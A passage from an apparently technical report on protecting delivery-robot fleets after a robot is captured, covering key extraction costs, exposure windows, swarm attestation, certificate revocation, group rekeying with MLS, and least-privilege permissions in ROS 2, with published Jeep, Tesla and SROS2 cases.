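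This argument seems right for ordinary theft. Somebody who steals a delivery robot for its battery won't spend €10,000 to learn its identity key. But the first attacker pays most of the cost. Wouters published the design of his device, so people who use it don't have to repeat his research.

An attack might cost €100,000 to research and €500 for each extraction, while access to one robot might be worth €300 to a thief. If every robot has its own key, the thief loses €200 on each one, even if somebody else has already done the research. If all 500 robots share one key, a single extraction gives access worth €150,000, which exceeds the €100,500 cost of the research and the extraction. A chip that is good enough for a fleet with separate keys can therefore be far too weak for a fleet with a shared key.

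A state laboratory may not care about the cost, so the time needed to extract the key matters more. If a thief takes robot 217 at ten in the evening and extracting the key from its TPM takes three hours, they have a copy by one in the morning. If the company notices the loss at seven and revokes the key at once, the thief has had six hours to use the copy. If extraction takes two weeks, the key has been revoked by the time the thief copies it. Even then, the thief may have spent the night using the intact robot's identity.

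Revoking a captured robot's credentials does not protect the data on its disk. Encryption can delay a captor until next week's delivery routes are out of date, but a floor plan of a customer's building may stay accurate for years.

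## Detecting a loss and revoking credentials, 1998 to 2026

The length of the exposure window after the theft of robot 217 depends on three delays:

exposure window = D + P − U.

A thief can use stolen credentials for a period of D + P − U. D is the time from the theft until the company notices it, P is the further time until every server and robot refuses the credentials, and U is the time the thief needs before first using them. If the result is negative, the credentials stop working before the thief can use them.

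Suppose again that the thief takes the robot at ten in the evening and has its key by one in the morning, and that a technician notices the empty dock at seven. U is then 3 hours and D is 9. The company revokes the certificate immediately, and the fleet server rejects it from then on. But robot 340 is in a basement car park with no signal and doesn't receive the revocation until seven in the evening, so P is 12 hours and the window lasts 18. The table shows how improvements by the company would change the window.

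| Situation | D | P | U | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 9 h | 12 h | 3 h | 18 h |
| Company notices within 15 minutes | 0.25 h | 12 h | 3 h | 9.25 h |
| All robots get the news within an hour | 9 h | 1 h | 3 h | 7 h |
| Both improvements | 0.25 h | 1 h | 3 h | None |
| Both, but the thief uses the robot intact | 0.25 h | 1 h | 0 h | 1.25 h |

The last row is the one to plan for, because the thief has nothing to extract.

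### Detecting capture by silence

A captor who wants to open a robot usually has to switch it off or carry it out of range. Other machines can then detect that it has stopped responding. Researchers have built several protocols on this idea, starting from existing attestation methods.

#### Checking a whole swarm at once

Checking thousands of devices one at a time is slow. *SEDA* (Asokan, Brasser and colleagues, 2015) spreads the work across the swarm.

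1. The owner sends a random number to one device, the initiator.
2. The initiator passes the request to its neighbours, which pass it to theirs, until the request has spread through the swarm in the shape of a tree.
3. Each device measures its own software and reports to the device above it, using a key that only the two of them share.
4. The device above checks the report, adds up how many devices in its branch have passed, and sends the total upwards.
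5. The initiator signs the final count. The owner accepts it only if every device has passed.

Asokan and colleagues simulated up to 1,000,000 devices, with a delay of 20 milliseconds per radio link. In tree-shaped networks, the running time grew logarithmically with the number of devices. Signing was the slowest step on weak hardware. They estimated that an 8 MHz processor would take 57 seconds to produce the initiator's one signature, compared with about a third of a second on a 24 MHz design.

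The protocol assumes that an adversary attacks only software, and only remotely. Asokan and colleagues acknowledge that someone with one device's keys could forge the results for that device and every device below it in the tree. If the initiator has two branches of equal size, an adversary who captures the device at the top of one can forge results for half the swarm. They suggest having each device report to the two devices above it, which works unless an adversary captures two neighbours.

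For very large swarms, they also suggest checking a random sample, about 9 per cent of the devices when there are more than 100,000. This is a reasonable way to estimate how far an infection has spread, but a 9 per cent sample will miss a single captured robot 91 per cent of the time.

#### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a short message that a device sends at regular intervals to show that it is still present. *DARPA* (Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2016) added heartbeats to swarm attestation. The name stands for Device Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks, not for the US military research agency. Each device broadcasts a heartbeat with the time and proof of its identity, forwards those from other devices, and records which ones arrive. The owner collects the records at the next check. Even if an adversary captures all the devices but one, the owner can detect the capture from the heartbeats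 missing from the remaining device's record.

A device can be away without anyone noticing for at most

heartbeat interval + 2 × clock error + longest message delay,

and this has to be shorter than the quickest possible attack. In a simulation of 1,000 devices with slow radios, a round of heartbeats took about 13 seconds. If that is the longest delay and the clocks agree to within a second, the fleet can detect a ten-minute attack with a heartbeat every 585 seconds. To detect a one-minute attack, it needs one at least every 45 seconds.

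Ibrahim and colleagues thought that attacks on a chip's interior would take several hours to weeks. They set aside attacks that leave the device running, such as measuring its power use, because somebody would probably notice the bulky equipment. That may be true in an office, but a thief who takes a robot from a pavement at night can put it in a van with the equipment already inside. If the van has mobile coverage, the robot can keep sending heartbeats, so the company should check the robot's position as well as its heartbeats. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024), a review of this research, found that few protocols consider an adversary who attacks a device without opening it.

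The estimate of several hours also looks optimistic, given the attacks on sensor nodes and the YubiKey that needed the device for only minutes.

Heartbeats also add a lot of traffic when every device has to forward everyone else's. The lighter version of the protocol reports only whether any device was missing at some point, not which one, so a single lost message can make every device in the fleet suspect.

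#### Shutting out a silent device automatically

*Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) combined detection with revocation. In its protocol, SCAP, one leader creates a new secret in each period. Each device passes the secret only to neighbours that can prove they have the previous one. A device that is offline for a whole period misses one secret, so it cannot obtain the next. Since all devices use the latest secret to protect their messages, the absent device is excluded from the group without anyone deciding to revoke it.

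This takes far fewer messages. In simulations with fixed tree-shaped networks, a new secret reached 500,000 devices in under 2.3 seconds. Each device in a two-branch tree transmitted about 104 bytes per period. If the leader fails, the others elect a new one.

SCAP can also identify the captured devices if they are fewer than half of the total. It still works only if the captor takes the device offline for long enough, because a device that stays in contact receives each new secret as usual.

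#### Why a flat battery looks like a theft

Healthy robots go silent too. *PADS* (2018), a swarm attestation protocol for devices that move around, lists several innocent reasons: a device may be busy, saving its battery or out of range. A compromised device may also stay silent to avoid a check, and an outside observer can't tell these cases apart.

Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer simulated how often the protocol would shut out a healthy device. Their devices moved at random through a square kilometre, with a radio range of 50 metres and a new secret every two and a half minutes. With 60 devices, the protocol ran for an average of 2.4 days before it shut out a healthy one. With 90, it ran for about 65 days. The usual cause was that a single device had moved away from the others and did not come within range of another in time. Faster computers would not have prevented this, and a longer period between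 secrets would have helped but also given a captor more time.

Jamming has the same effect as distance. Anyone who jams a healthy robot for a whole period can get it expelled, which is much easier than capturing it. But as Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer point out, jamming cannot make a captured device look healthy.

If lost contact triggers an alarm, false alarms will outnumber thefts. When each of a company's 500 robots loses contact for ten minutes once a week, the company gets about 71 alarms a day. If thieves take one robot a month, there are more than 2,000 false alarms for every real one. No operator would investigate them all carefully, and revoking a certificate each time would keep technicians busy re-enrolling robots that were never stolen.

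A more practical approach is to suspend a robot's permissions after a few minutes of silence and restore them automatically if it returns soon. After a longer absence, a technician inspects the robot and gives it new keys. The longest absence allowed without an inspection should be the shortest time in which somebody could extract the keys, so hardware that slows extraction also reduces the number of inspections. For example, the company can restore a robot that was offline in a basement for an hour if extraction takes at least two hours, but even a short gap is suspicious if extraction takes one minute.

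### Four ways to refuse a stolen certificate

Once the company decides that robot 217 is lost, it can cancel the certificate in several ways. They differ most in how they affect a robot that is out of contact.

| Method | How others learn that 217 is out | A robot out of contact |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | The company sends out a signed list of cancelled certificates | Accepts 217 until it gets the new list or the certificate expires |
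| Online check | Each robot asks a server whether a certificate is still good | Has to accept everyone or refuse everyone |
| Short-lived certificate | The server stops renewing 217's certificate | Refuses 217 after it expires, but others refuse the robot too if its own certificate runs out |
| Allow-list | The company removes 217 from the list of approved units | Accepts 217 until it gets the new list |

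**Revocation lists** are small for a fleet of this size. Listing ten stolen robots by 8-byte identifiers takes 80 bytes, plus a signature. Because the company signs the list, robots can pass it along without having to trust each other. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) cites a simulation in which cars spread a list across Zurich this way within a few hours, starting from one roadside transmitter.

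**Online checks** are up to date, but a thief with a jammer can block them. If robots accept every robot when the server does not answer, the thief can bring robot 217 back into the fleet. If they refuse every robot, they can no longer work together.

**Short-lived certificates** limit P without anyone having to notify the other robots of a loss. With 12-hour certificates, robot 217's last one expires at most 12 hours after the company stops renewing it, even if robot 340 is offline all week. With the 30-day operational certificate that robot 217 received when it enrolled, expiry could take a month. Robot 340 needs a reliable clock, since an adversary who can set it back can make an expired certificate look valid.

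Short-lived certificates require healthy robots to report regularly. Brecht and colleagues noted that frequent renewal could make revocation lists unnecessary for cars, but doubted that cars would have good enough connections. Delivery robots that return to a depot every night can meet this requirement much more easily. If they renew 12-hour certificates every six hours, the company has six hours to repair a broken certificate server before any robot stops working.

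**Allow-lists** grow with the number of robots in service, whereas revocation lists grow with the number lost. But allow-lists also exclude units the company does not know about, including fake robot identities created with a stolen enrolment credential. They work especially well when every connection goes through a few servers, as with Ukraine's restriction of Starlink service to approved terminals.

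A company can combine these methods, using short-lived certificates to guarantee a limit on how long a captured robot's credentials work and a signed revocation list to let robots with a signal reject them sooner. It also has to decide what a robot should do when its list is too old. A robot that has received no update for a day could finish its own delivery but stop accepting instructions from other robots.

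### Revoking a car that has thousands of names

Revocation is unusually difficult in vehicle-to-vehicle systems. Each car broadcasts signed messages giving its position and speed up to ten times a second, so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a collision. If a car always signed with the same certificate, anyone with a few receivers could follow it around a city, so designers give each car many certificates with no name on them, called pseudonyms, to switch between.

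A captured car's credentials are hard to cancel. *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016) cites a European recommendation to load a car with about 1,500 pseudonym certificates for a year. The authorities can refuse to issue more, but an adversary can use the remaining ones until they expire. According to *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022), the authorities in the European system only refuse to issue more, while those in the American system also tell other cars to reject the existing certificates.

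#### One list entry for 3,120 certificates

Brecht and colleagues described the American design, which was meant to serve 300 million vehicles. Each car gets at least 20 certificates per week, with up to three years' worth issued in advance, or 3,120 certificates at the minimum rate. Listing an 8-byte identifier for each of these would take about 25 kilobytes per revoked car, or 250 megabytes for 10,000 cars.

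The design replaces all those identifiers with two secret numbers, or seeds. Two separate organisations, called linkage authorities, each choose a random starting seed for the car and compute a new one for each week:

seed for this week = H(authority's name, seed for last week).

H is a one-way hash function, so anyone who knows this week's seed can compute next week's but not last week's. Each authority then uses the week's seed to produce 20 numbers, one for each certificate. The organisation that issues the certificates combines the two authorities' numbers for each certificate and puts the result, the linkage value, in that certificate. To an outsider, the 20 linkage values look unrelated.

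To revoke the car, the authorities publish its two seeds for the current week. Every other car computes the 20 linkage values that follow from them and rejects any message whose certificate contains one. Each following week, the other cars hash the seeds and repeat the process. One entry of about 40 bytes therefore cancels all of the revoked car's remaining certificates. Because nobody can run the hash backwards, the car's journeys in earlier weeks stay private.

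Brecht and colleagues expected every car to store a list of at least 10,000 revoked cars, which takes about 400 kilobytes. That is only one in 30,000 of the planned vehicles. If the list were longer, some cars would have to keep only the most important entries. *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020) addresses this by trying to give each car the entries that matter for its current trip.

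Having 20 certificates valid at once also lets a captor make one car look like 20 until the revocation takes effect. Brecht and colleagues accepted this risk in exchange for privacy and less wasted storage.

Most robot fleets do not need pseudonyms. Delivery robots, for example, already display their owner's name. The seeds could still be useful for robots that work for months without contact, such as those surveying remote land. The owner could load each robot with a separate certificate for every day and cancel all the remaining ones with a single revocation entry.

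#### Ordering a car to erase its own keys

Another approach is to send the order to the captured unit itself. *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* (2009) describes a signed "kill" command that the authority sends to the car's security module through the nearest roadside transmitter. If an adversary blocks the command, which anyone who has stolen a robot can do by keeping it in a metal box, the authority has to fall back on a revocation list.

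*Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) discusses putting revocation orders in regular heartbeat messages to a car's security module. If the module also stops signing when the heartbeats stop, a thief gains nothing by blocking them. This works only while the module resists tampering, and it disables healthy cars where there is no signal. *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024) called V2X standards vague about how to handle revocation.

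### Removing a robot from a group

Revoking unit 217's certificate stops it from joining new conversations, but the unit may still hold an existing group's key, so the company has to give every other member a new one. In a group of 1,024, encrypting the new key separately for each of the other members takes 1,023 messages. Armies used this method to rekey by radio.

#### How a key tree needs only 19

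In 1998 researchers proposed arranging the keys in a tree. In a group of eight robots, numbered 1 to 8, each robot has its own key, which it shares with the server. The robots are also divided into pairs and into sets of four. Each pair and each set of four shares a key, and all eight share the group key. Robot 8 therefore knows its own key, the key for 7 and 8, the key for 5 to 8, and the group key.

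If somebody steals robot 8, the server replaces the last three of these.

1. It encrypts the new pair key for robot 7 under robot 7's own key. This takes one encryption.
2. It encrypts the new key for the four under the new pair key, for robot 7, and under the old key shared by 5 and 6. This takes two.
3. It encrypts the new group key under the new key for the four, which 5, 6 and 7 now have, and under the old key shared by 1 to 4. This takes two more.

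The server has sent five encrypted keys instead of seven. Robot 8 cannot decrypt any of them, because each is encrypted with a key that is either new or one Robot 8 never had.

The saving is much larger in a bigger group. In a full binary tree with n members, the server sends 2 × log₂(n) − 1 encrypted keys to remove one member. For 1,024 members, that is 2 × 10 − 1 = 19 encrypted keys, and each robot stores 11 keys. For robot 217's fleet of 500, the server sends at most 17 encrypted keys instead of 499.

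The server can broadcast all 19 together, and each robot reads the ones it can. A robot that misses the broadcast keeps using the old group key, which 217 also has. Until it catches up, a captor within radio range can still read its group messages and send it false ones. The server stores every key in the tree, so an intruder there can read everything.

#### What Messaging Layer Security adds

The Internet Engineering Task Force published Messaging Layer Security (MLS) as RFC 9420 in 2023. MLS keeps the tree but uses public-key cryptography, so the members generate the secrets themselves and the server that passes on their messages cannot read them. To remove robot 217, another member discards the tree's keys that 217 knew, creates new secrets for its own branch and encrypts them for the other remaining members. Only the remaining members can then compute the new group key.

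*Private Hierarchical Governance for Encrypted Messaging* (2024) credits the tree method in MLS with two strong guarantees. Forward secrecy means that someone who captures today's keys cannot use them to read earlier messages, as long as members delete their old keys. It would have protected much of the old traffic that worried American officials after the loss of the Pueblo. Post-compromise security means that the group can recover after somebody copies a member's secrets. If a thief copies robot 217's memory and returns the robot, the copied group secrets stop working once 217 has contributed fresh ones. The company should also replace 217's signing key, or the thief may be able to rejoin the group as 217.

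MLS comes from chat applications, where phones can usually reach a server. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Architecture* (Beurdouche, Rescorla and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a messaging protocol that protects against eavesdropping and tampering. MLS requires all members to agree on the order of changes to the group. Suppose a hill splits a swarm of drones in two, and one half removes drone 12 while the other adds drone 30. Each half now has a different group key, and when the halves meet again, they cannot simply merge their versions of the group.

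*Distributed MLS* (Xue, Lukefahr and Hale, 2025) proposed a variant of MLS for groups that cannot agree on the order of messages that change the group. Its last revision, from October 2025, expired the following April without becoming a standard. *BPSec-MLS* (Tian and Westland, 2025) adapted MLS to space links, where messages may take a long time to arrive. It was meant to replace fixed shared keys, which make it hard to remove one device. A robot fleet with a single key has the same problem.

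Several trials have tested Messaging Layer Security (MLS) on drones. *Utilizing the Messaging Layer Security Protocol in a Lossy Communications Aerial Swarm* reports adding an early version to an experimental swarm with unreliable radio links, both in simulation and on real aircraft. Engineers have also used MLS between a ScanEagle drone and an uncrewed boat. In benchmarks from 2026, MLS could handle the group sizes and message rates of a drone swarm, although one open-source library became too slow at adding and removing members as groups grew. Processing power therefore seems to be a smaller obstacle than getting units to agree on group changes over an unreliable network.

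### Revoking healthy robots by mistake or by attack

An attacker who steals a fleet administrator's password can revoke all 500 certificates without breaking any robot's key, and every robot that follows the rules will then refuse the other 499. Brecht and colleagues listed widespread false revocation among the attacks on their vehicle system. An earlier risk assessment had concluded that this would not directly endanger lives, because the system warned drivers but did not control the cars.

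That conclusion does not apply to machines that need the network to move. A drone that loses its certificate in flight still has to land, and a warehouse robot still has to avoid people. Designers should make these functions work without a valid certificate so that a revoked robot can stop safely.

In Brecht and colleagues' design, the office that investigates misbehaviour cannot revoke a car's credentials alone. It needs information from the certificate issuer, the registration office and both linkage authorities, which belong to separate organisations to protect privacy. Brecht and colleagues recommend that the issuer and linkage authorities demand proof that a request is genuine, limit the number of requests, and keep records for regular audits.

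A delivery company is too small to involve five organisations, but it can require two people to approve any large revocation. It can also limit each administrator to revoking, say, five robots an hour, which is still plenty for ordinary theft. An intruder with one stolen account would then need 100 hours to disable the fleet, and somebody would surely notice before then.

The vehicle system allows separate revocation lists for different types of device, with different signers. Someone who takes over one signer can falsely revoke only the devices that signer's list covers. A company with depots in ten cities could keep a separate list and signer for each city, so that a stolen account in one city could not stop robots in the other nine.

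**Signing every revocation notice.** The November 2026 drone scheme by Yadav, Dixit and Kasbekar protects revocation broadcasts with a signature from the ground station and a periodically replaced group key. The signature is more important because a captured drone may hold the current group key. If that key were enough to authenticate a broadcast, the captor could expel healthy drones. Letting robots vote on which robots to expel has a similar weakness if the captor has cloned one of them.

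**Avoiding false matches in revocation lists.** *Secure Vehicular Communication Systems* discusses a compressed revocation list that occasionally matches a valid certificate. A car with many pseudonyms can tolerate this by switching to another. A false match would put a robot with only one certificate out of service, so its owner should use an exact list, which is small anyway.

An attacker can also compromise the highest certificate authority in the vehicle system. Brecht and colleagues therefore let a group of electors replace it if enough of them sign. A system with 2n + 1 electors tolerates the loss of n, so one with five electors still works after two of their keys are stolen. Cars can accept the new authority over the network, without a visit to a workshop.

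Restoring a healthy robot to the fleet is harder than revoking its credentials. In the vehicle system, nobody can undo a published revocation, and the owner has to wipe the car's unit and set it up again in a secure place. Brecht and colleagues advise against reinstating the old credentials. That is sensible when somebody may have copied the keys, but setting up 500 robots again after a false alarm could take days.

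A temporary suspension would make such mistakes less harmful. The company could have each suspension lapse after 12 hours unless a second person confirms it, since by then somebody should know whether the robot is missing. An intruder could then stop the fleet for half a day but not permanently. Lifting a confirmed revocation should require at least as many approvals as making one, or an intruder could use the same stolen account to bring robot 217 back.

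## Limiting what each robot can reach, 2015 to 2026

Least privilege limits what a thief can do with a stolen robot's credentials before the company revokes them. Designers apply it by restricting which machines the robot can contact and which requests those machines accept. Research on Jeeps in 2015 and Teslas in 2017 showed what can happen without such limits.

### Cars that strangers could reach

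Researchers had sent false commands over cars' internal networks since 2010, but critics objected that an attacker would need to be close to the car. Valasek and Miller answered this objection by remotely controlling some functions of an unmodified 2014 Jeep Cherokee (*Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, 2015).

The Jeep's entertainment system, Uconnect, had a mobile connection through the American carrier Sprint. According to US-CERT's *Harman-Kardon Uconnect Vulnerability* (2015), it accepted connections from elsewhere on Sprint's network without checking who was connecting, and an attacker could use it to send commands to other parts of the car. Dark Reading's *Jeep Hack 0Day* reports that the researchers could control parts of the car including the steering, brakes, door locks and engine. IOActive (2015) named several other Chrysler, Dodge and Jeep models with the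 same system.

Sprint blocked the exposed port on its network, which protected all the cars at once without modifying any of them. But IC3's *Motor Vehicles Increasingly Vulnerable to Remote Exploits*, a US government notice, reports that a recall of almost 1.5 million vehicles was still necessary. The number of cars at risk and the researchers' plan to publish most of their work worried regulators.

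The Jeep had no need to accept connections from other Sprint customers, and its entertainment system had little need to command the brakes, yet both were possible. Sprint blocked the connections, but anyone who found another way into the entertainment system would still have had a path to the brakes.

### One Tesla and the server behind it

Jason Hughes sold parts from salvaged Teslas and reported security flaws to the company. In March 2017 he found that he could send commands to any car in its fleet. Electrek's *The Big Tesla Hack*, which made the case public in 2020, describes how he combined several small flaws to download copies of Tesla's server software. He then used his own car's private connection to Tesla to examine "Mothership", the server that exchanged commands and diagnostic data with every customer's car.

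A bug in Tesla's Mothership let Hughes authenticate as any Tesla if he knew its vehicle identification number, and one of Tesla's databases supplied the numbers. He could find a car's location and use Summon, a feature that moves a parked car a few dozen feet with nobody inside. During a phone call, Tesla's head of software security gave him the identification number of a nearby Tesla in California, and Hughes, at home in North Carolina, used Summon to move it. Tesla fixed the main bug within hours and the other flaws within days, and paid him $50,000.

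In 2026 Lars Moravy, a Tesla vice-president, told a US Senate committee that nobody had been able to take control of the company's vehicles and that nobody could access the driving controls from outside the car. Electrek's *Tesla exec tells Congress ‘no one has ever’ taken control* disputed this, citing Hughes. Even if Moravy is right about the driving controls, Hughes didn't need to break into them, because Tesla had designed its cars to obey a Summon command from the server. An attacker who controls a server that a car trusts can therefore misuse even a well-protected car.

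Tesla had a similar problem in April 2026, in software that collects data from its cars. GitLab's *Tesla Fleet Telemetry allows spoofing telemetry for arbitrary vehicles* (2026) explains that an attacker with one car's private key and certificate could impersonate any other car to the server. This time the damage was much smaller. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-32137* (2026) rates the flaw 5.9 out of 10, since it let an attacker submit false data about other cars but not command them.

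### Closing the paths between robots

If delivery robots can all contact each other, every pair is a possible route for an attack. Restricting each robot in a fleet of 500 to contacting only the fleet server leaves 500 connections to watch and prevents a thief with one robot from sending anything directly to another. Many Wi-Fi access points have a setting that stops connected devices from contacting each other, and a mobile carrier can do the same for a company's SIM cards.

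The company also has to separate the robots from its other machines. IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial control systems, recommends grouping equipment into zones with similar security needs and sending all traffic between zones through controlled crossings, or "conduits". The company might put its robots in one zone, depot doors and chargers in another, the fleet server in a third and the machine that signs updates in a fourth. If a firewall lets robots contact only the fleet server, a thief using robot 217's connection can't try a password on the signing machine.

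Zones can also be useful inside a robot. Moulard and colleagues give the example of a robot that follows a person and speeds up as the person gets further away. Third-party tracking software installed by the robot's maker could report a false distance and make the robot accelerate into the person. They recommend giving each component access only to the channels it needs, and separating internet-facing channels from those used only within the robot.

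A zone gives every machine in it the same access, so it does little to contain a stolen robot in a zone of 500. Under zero trust, a machine gets no authority from its place on the network. NIST SP 800-207, the US government's 2020 guide to zero trust, describes one component that decides whether to allow each access request and another that enforces the decision.

Suppose robot 217 requests that the fleet server open the front door of an apartment building. The server checks the robot's certificate, confirms that nobody has reported the robot missing, and looks for a current delivery at that address. If a thief uses the captured robot to request access to a different building, the server rejects the request, even though the certificate is valid and the request came from the right network. An hour after the delivery, the server should also reject requests to open the first building.

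In November 2025 the US Department of Defense published zero-trust guidance for operational technology, meaning computers that control physical equipment. Zero trust is harder to apply to these computers than to office computers, because many of them are old and can't run additional security software. Weapons also have to work when jamming cuts them off from the server that approves requests. A disconnected machine needs to carry its permissions, for example in a signed file with an expiry date.

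### A permission for one robot

Many fleets exchange messages through a broker, a server that receives each message on a named channel and passes it to the machines that subscribe to that channel. The company can attach rules to each robot's certificate. In plain words, robot 217's might be:

- Robot 217 may send messages on the channels "fleet/217/position" and "fleet/217/status".
- Robot 217 may receive messages on the channel "fleet/217/tasks".
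- The broker refuses everything else.

A wildcard is a symbol that stands for any name. A developer in a hurry might use one to write a single rule: "Any robot with a valid certificate may send and receive messages on any channel that begins with 'fleet/'." Everything works during testing, and nobody has to change the rule when the company adds a robot or a channel. But somebody who steals robot 217 can send tasks to the other 499.

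| Rule for each certificate | What robot 217's thief can read | What the thief can send |
|---|---|---|
| Own channels only | Robot 217's tasks | False reports from robot 217 |
| Receive on all channels, send only on its own | Tasks and positions of all 500 robots | False reports from robot 217 |
| Send and receive on all channels | Tasks and positions of all 500 robots | Tasks for any robot, and false reports from any robot |

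The middle rule is easy to overlook because it gives no control over other robots, but it exposes every customer's deliveries.

The company can give all 500 robots separate permissions by writing one template with a blank for the robot's number, which the broker fills in whenever a robot connects. The broker must take the number from the certificate and ignore any number the robot supplies. Otherwise a thief can present robot 217's genuine certificate and claim to be robot 340, much as an attacker could with Tesla's data-collection server. Shark's vacuums, DJI's Romo and the Hookii mower also lacked an effective rule restricting each machine to its own channels.

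None of this helps if an intruder takes over the broker, which can send a message on any channel. The fleet manager can guard against that by signing each task with a key the broker does not have, so that robots can reject unsigned tasks.

### How ROS 2 checks permissions without a broker

Many warehouse robots, farm machines and research robots run the open-source framework ROS 2. A robot's software consists of programs called nodes, such as one that reads the camera and another that drives the wheels. Nodes exchange messages on named channels called topics. In the original ROS, every node had to connect to a central master node. ROS 2 normally uses the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a standard for sending messages directly between programs, including those on different robots.

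ROS 2 has no broker to refuse messages, so nodes have to check each other's permissions. They can do this with SROS2, the optional security features of ROS 2.

1. The owner sets up a certificate authority, a key pair for signing the system's certificates and permissions.
2. The authority signs an identity certificate and a permission file for each "enclave", a group of one or more nodes that follow the same rules. The permission file lists the topics on which they may send or receive.
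3. When a node starts, it presents both documents to the other nodes it wants to communicate with.
4. The other nodes check the signatures using their own copies of the authority's certificate.
5. If the documents are valid, the nodes agree on encryption keys and allow each other only the listed topics.

A thief can read robot 217's permission file but can't usefully edit it, since adding even a space invalidates the signature. To give the robot wider permissions, the thief would need the authority's private key. ROS 2's *Understanding the security keystore* points out that anyone with this key can change the rules and add new members, and that robots don't need it to run. The owner should therefore keep it off the robots. A developer who copies the whole folder of security files onto all 500 robots would give the key to anyone who steals one.

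Each robot can have its own authority, or the whole fleet can share one. If the fleet shares one, only the permission files keep the robots apart. With separate authorities, nodes on robot 340 don't trust nodes on robot 217, and the robots can communicate through the fleet server instead. This seems the better choice for delivery robots that rarely need to communicate directly.

Encryption alone does not limit what each robot can reach. In the first demonstration in ROS 2's *Try SROS2 in Linux*, nodes authenticate each other and encrypt their messages, but any authenticated node can use every topic. The second demonstration adds permission files that limit the nodes to one main topic. RTI, which sells DDS software, gives a stricter example, in which one program may only send messages, and only on a single topic. Another program may use all the existing topics, but RTI lists them by name,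 so it gets no access to topics added later.

Zenoh, a newer messaging system, can replace DDS in ROS 2. ROS 2's *Setting up security* describes a tool that creates Zenoh's security settings from the same policies, so an owner who switches does not have to rewrite the permissions.

### What a hostile robot could do in 2022

*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines a fleet whose owner had set up SROS2 correctly but where an adversary fully controlled one robot. The adversary could use that robot's certificate but could not forge another or break the encryption. A thief who has extracted robot 217's credentials has much the same powers.

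The team built a mathematical model of how ROS 2 nodes communicate and used a model checker to search it for states that broke security rules. The team found four weaknesses in the three most used versions of ROS 2. The search was designed to find real flaws, but not all of them.

Two of the weaknesses let a robot keep permissions that its owner had withdrawn. When the owner issued a narrower permission file, the old one still had a valid signature, so a hostile robot could keep using it. ROS 2 also applied new permissions only when a node restarted its connection, so a hostile robot could keep its old permissions by not restarting. The third weakness was a default setting that signed certain messages without encrypting them, which revealed which robots used which topics. The fourth was that many permission files in official example projects contained unnecessary information about other nodes.

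Deng and colleagues tested the consequences in simulated buildings. In an airport, the control system gave a hostile cleaning robot access to the automatic doors in one area at a time. The robot kept each permission as it moved on, until it could close doors in all the cleaning areas and block other robots. On a campus, a hostile robot sent false positions for another robot, and the controller then routed that robot into an obstacle. In a clinic, the team recorded robots' locations every minute and could tell which were patrolling, guiding visitors or making deliveries.

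The researchers repeated the attacks with three small TurtleBot robots in a replica of an Amazon warehouse setup. The targeted robots drove into walls and each other when their obstacle avoidance was off. When it was on, they stopped working because it conflicted with the controller's instructions. A robot's local safety functions can therefore make an attack cause a stoppage instead of a collision, which is a good reason to keep them independent of the network.

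The airport test matters most for capture. A company may think that robot 217 can open only the doors on tonight's route when it can still open every door on every route it has had since entering service. One remedy is to issue permission files that expire each night, but the software has to check the expiry dates properly. Cybersecurity Help's *Improper Certificate Validation in Fast DDS* (2025) describes a flaw that led a popular DDS product to accept permissions from an authority whose certificate had expired. A patch is available.

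#### A stronger check and what it costs

Deng and colleagues proposed an extra layer of encryption. The sender encrypts each message with a fresh key, then encrypts that key separately for every approved receiver and signs the result. A hostile robot with an old permission might still receive the message but can't read it. Receivers also check the signature against a list of approved senders and discard messages from anyone else. In repeat tests, the extra layer stopped the attacks that used the first three weaknesses.

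The extra layer added about 4 milliseconds to each message. It raised processor use on the TurtleBots from 42.5 to 62.9 per cent in a navigation task and from 45.2 to 72.3 per cent in an exploration task. ROS 2's own security barely increased processor use. The team considered the overhead acceptable for robots like the TurtleBots but warned that it might be too much for very small swarm robots.

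The method doesn't stop a hostile robot from flooding others with messages. It also depends on up-to-date lists of approved senders and receivers, and a robot that is out of contact receives changes to those lists late, as it would with a revocation list.

### Revocation in ROS 2

The ROS 2 project responded to the study by adding instructions for revoking certificates. The study's website, *secure sros2* (2022), dates this change to the development version to July 2022. Canonical's *ROS 2 Humble security, a tour of the new and improved features* reports that, from the Humble release onwards, owners can include a revocation list with an enclave.

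In ROS 2's tutorial, the owner manually creates a revocation list and links it into the folder of each enclave that should use it. This is easy for the tutorial's two nodes, but for robot 217's fleet the company needs its own way to deliver the list to the other 499 robots and confirm that they are using it. Deng and colleagues noted in 2022 that no complete automatic solution existed.

RTI warns that revoking a certificate isn't enough to cut off a robot that is already connected. The owner also has to close every communication channel that the certificate helped to create. If robot 217 is already exchanging messages with robot 340, it may not need to show its certificate again. RTI's software can change the keys and shut out a revoked member without restarting the system. However, members with this feature cannot connect to those without it, so the owner has to upgrade the whole fleet together.

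RTI's security manual also covers allow-lists and revocation while a system is running. These details were slower to enter the DDS standard. OMG's *DDS-SECURITY 1.3b1 RTF*, a draft revision, adds common settings for revocation lists and online certificate checks, and lets an owner require either one.

### Security that is switched off

ROS 2 leaves all these protections off by default, even if the right certificates and permission files are on the robot. According to ROS 2's documentation, a node with faulty security files will also start without protection unless the owner selects a setting called "Enforce". A technician who makes a mistake in one file may see the robot working normally and assume that it is secure.

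Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many fleets use ROS 2's security features. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites surveys indicating that many systems have these features only partly configured, although their developers believe they are using ROS 2 security. RoboticsTehnologis asked in *Do warehouse AMR operators actually monitor their fleets for security in production?* whether operators watch their robots for signs of attack or just set up security and leave it alone. The only person who replied didn't answer the question, but said that the alliance supporting ROS was about to start improving ROS security.

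The setting matters less for nodes that communicate only inside one robot, if nothing outside can reach them. A designer who relies on this needs to test it from another robot on the same network, because a system that seems internal may be reachable from outside, as the Jeep's entertainment system was.

### Errors, delays and lost contact

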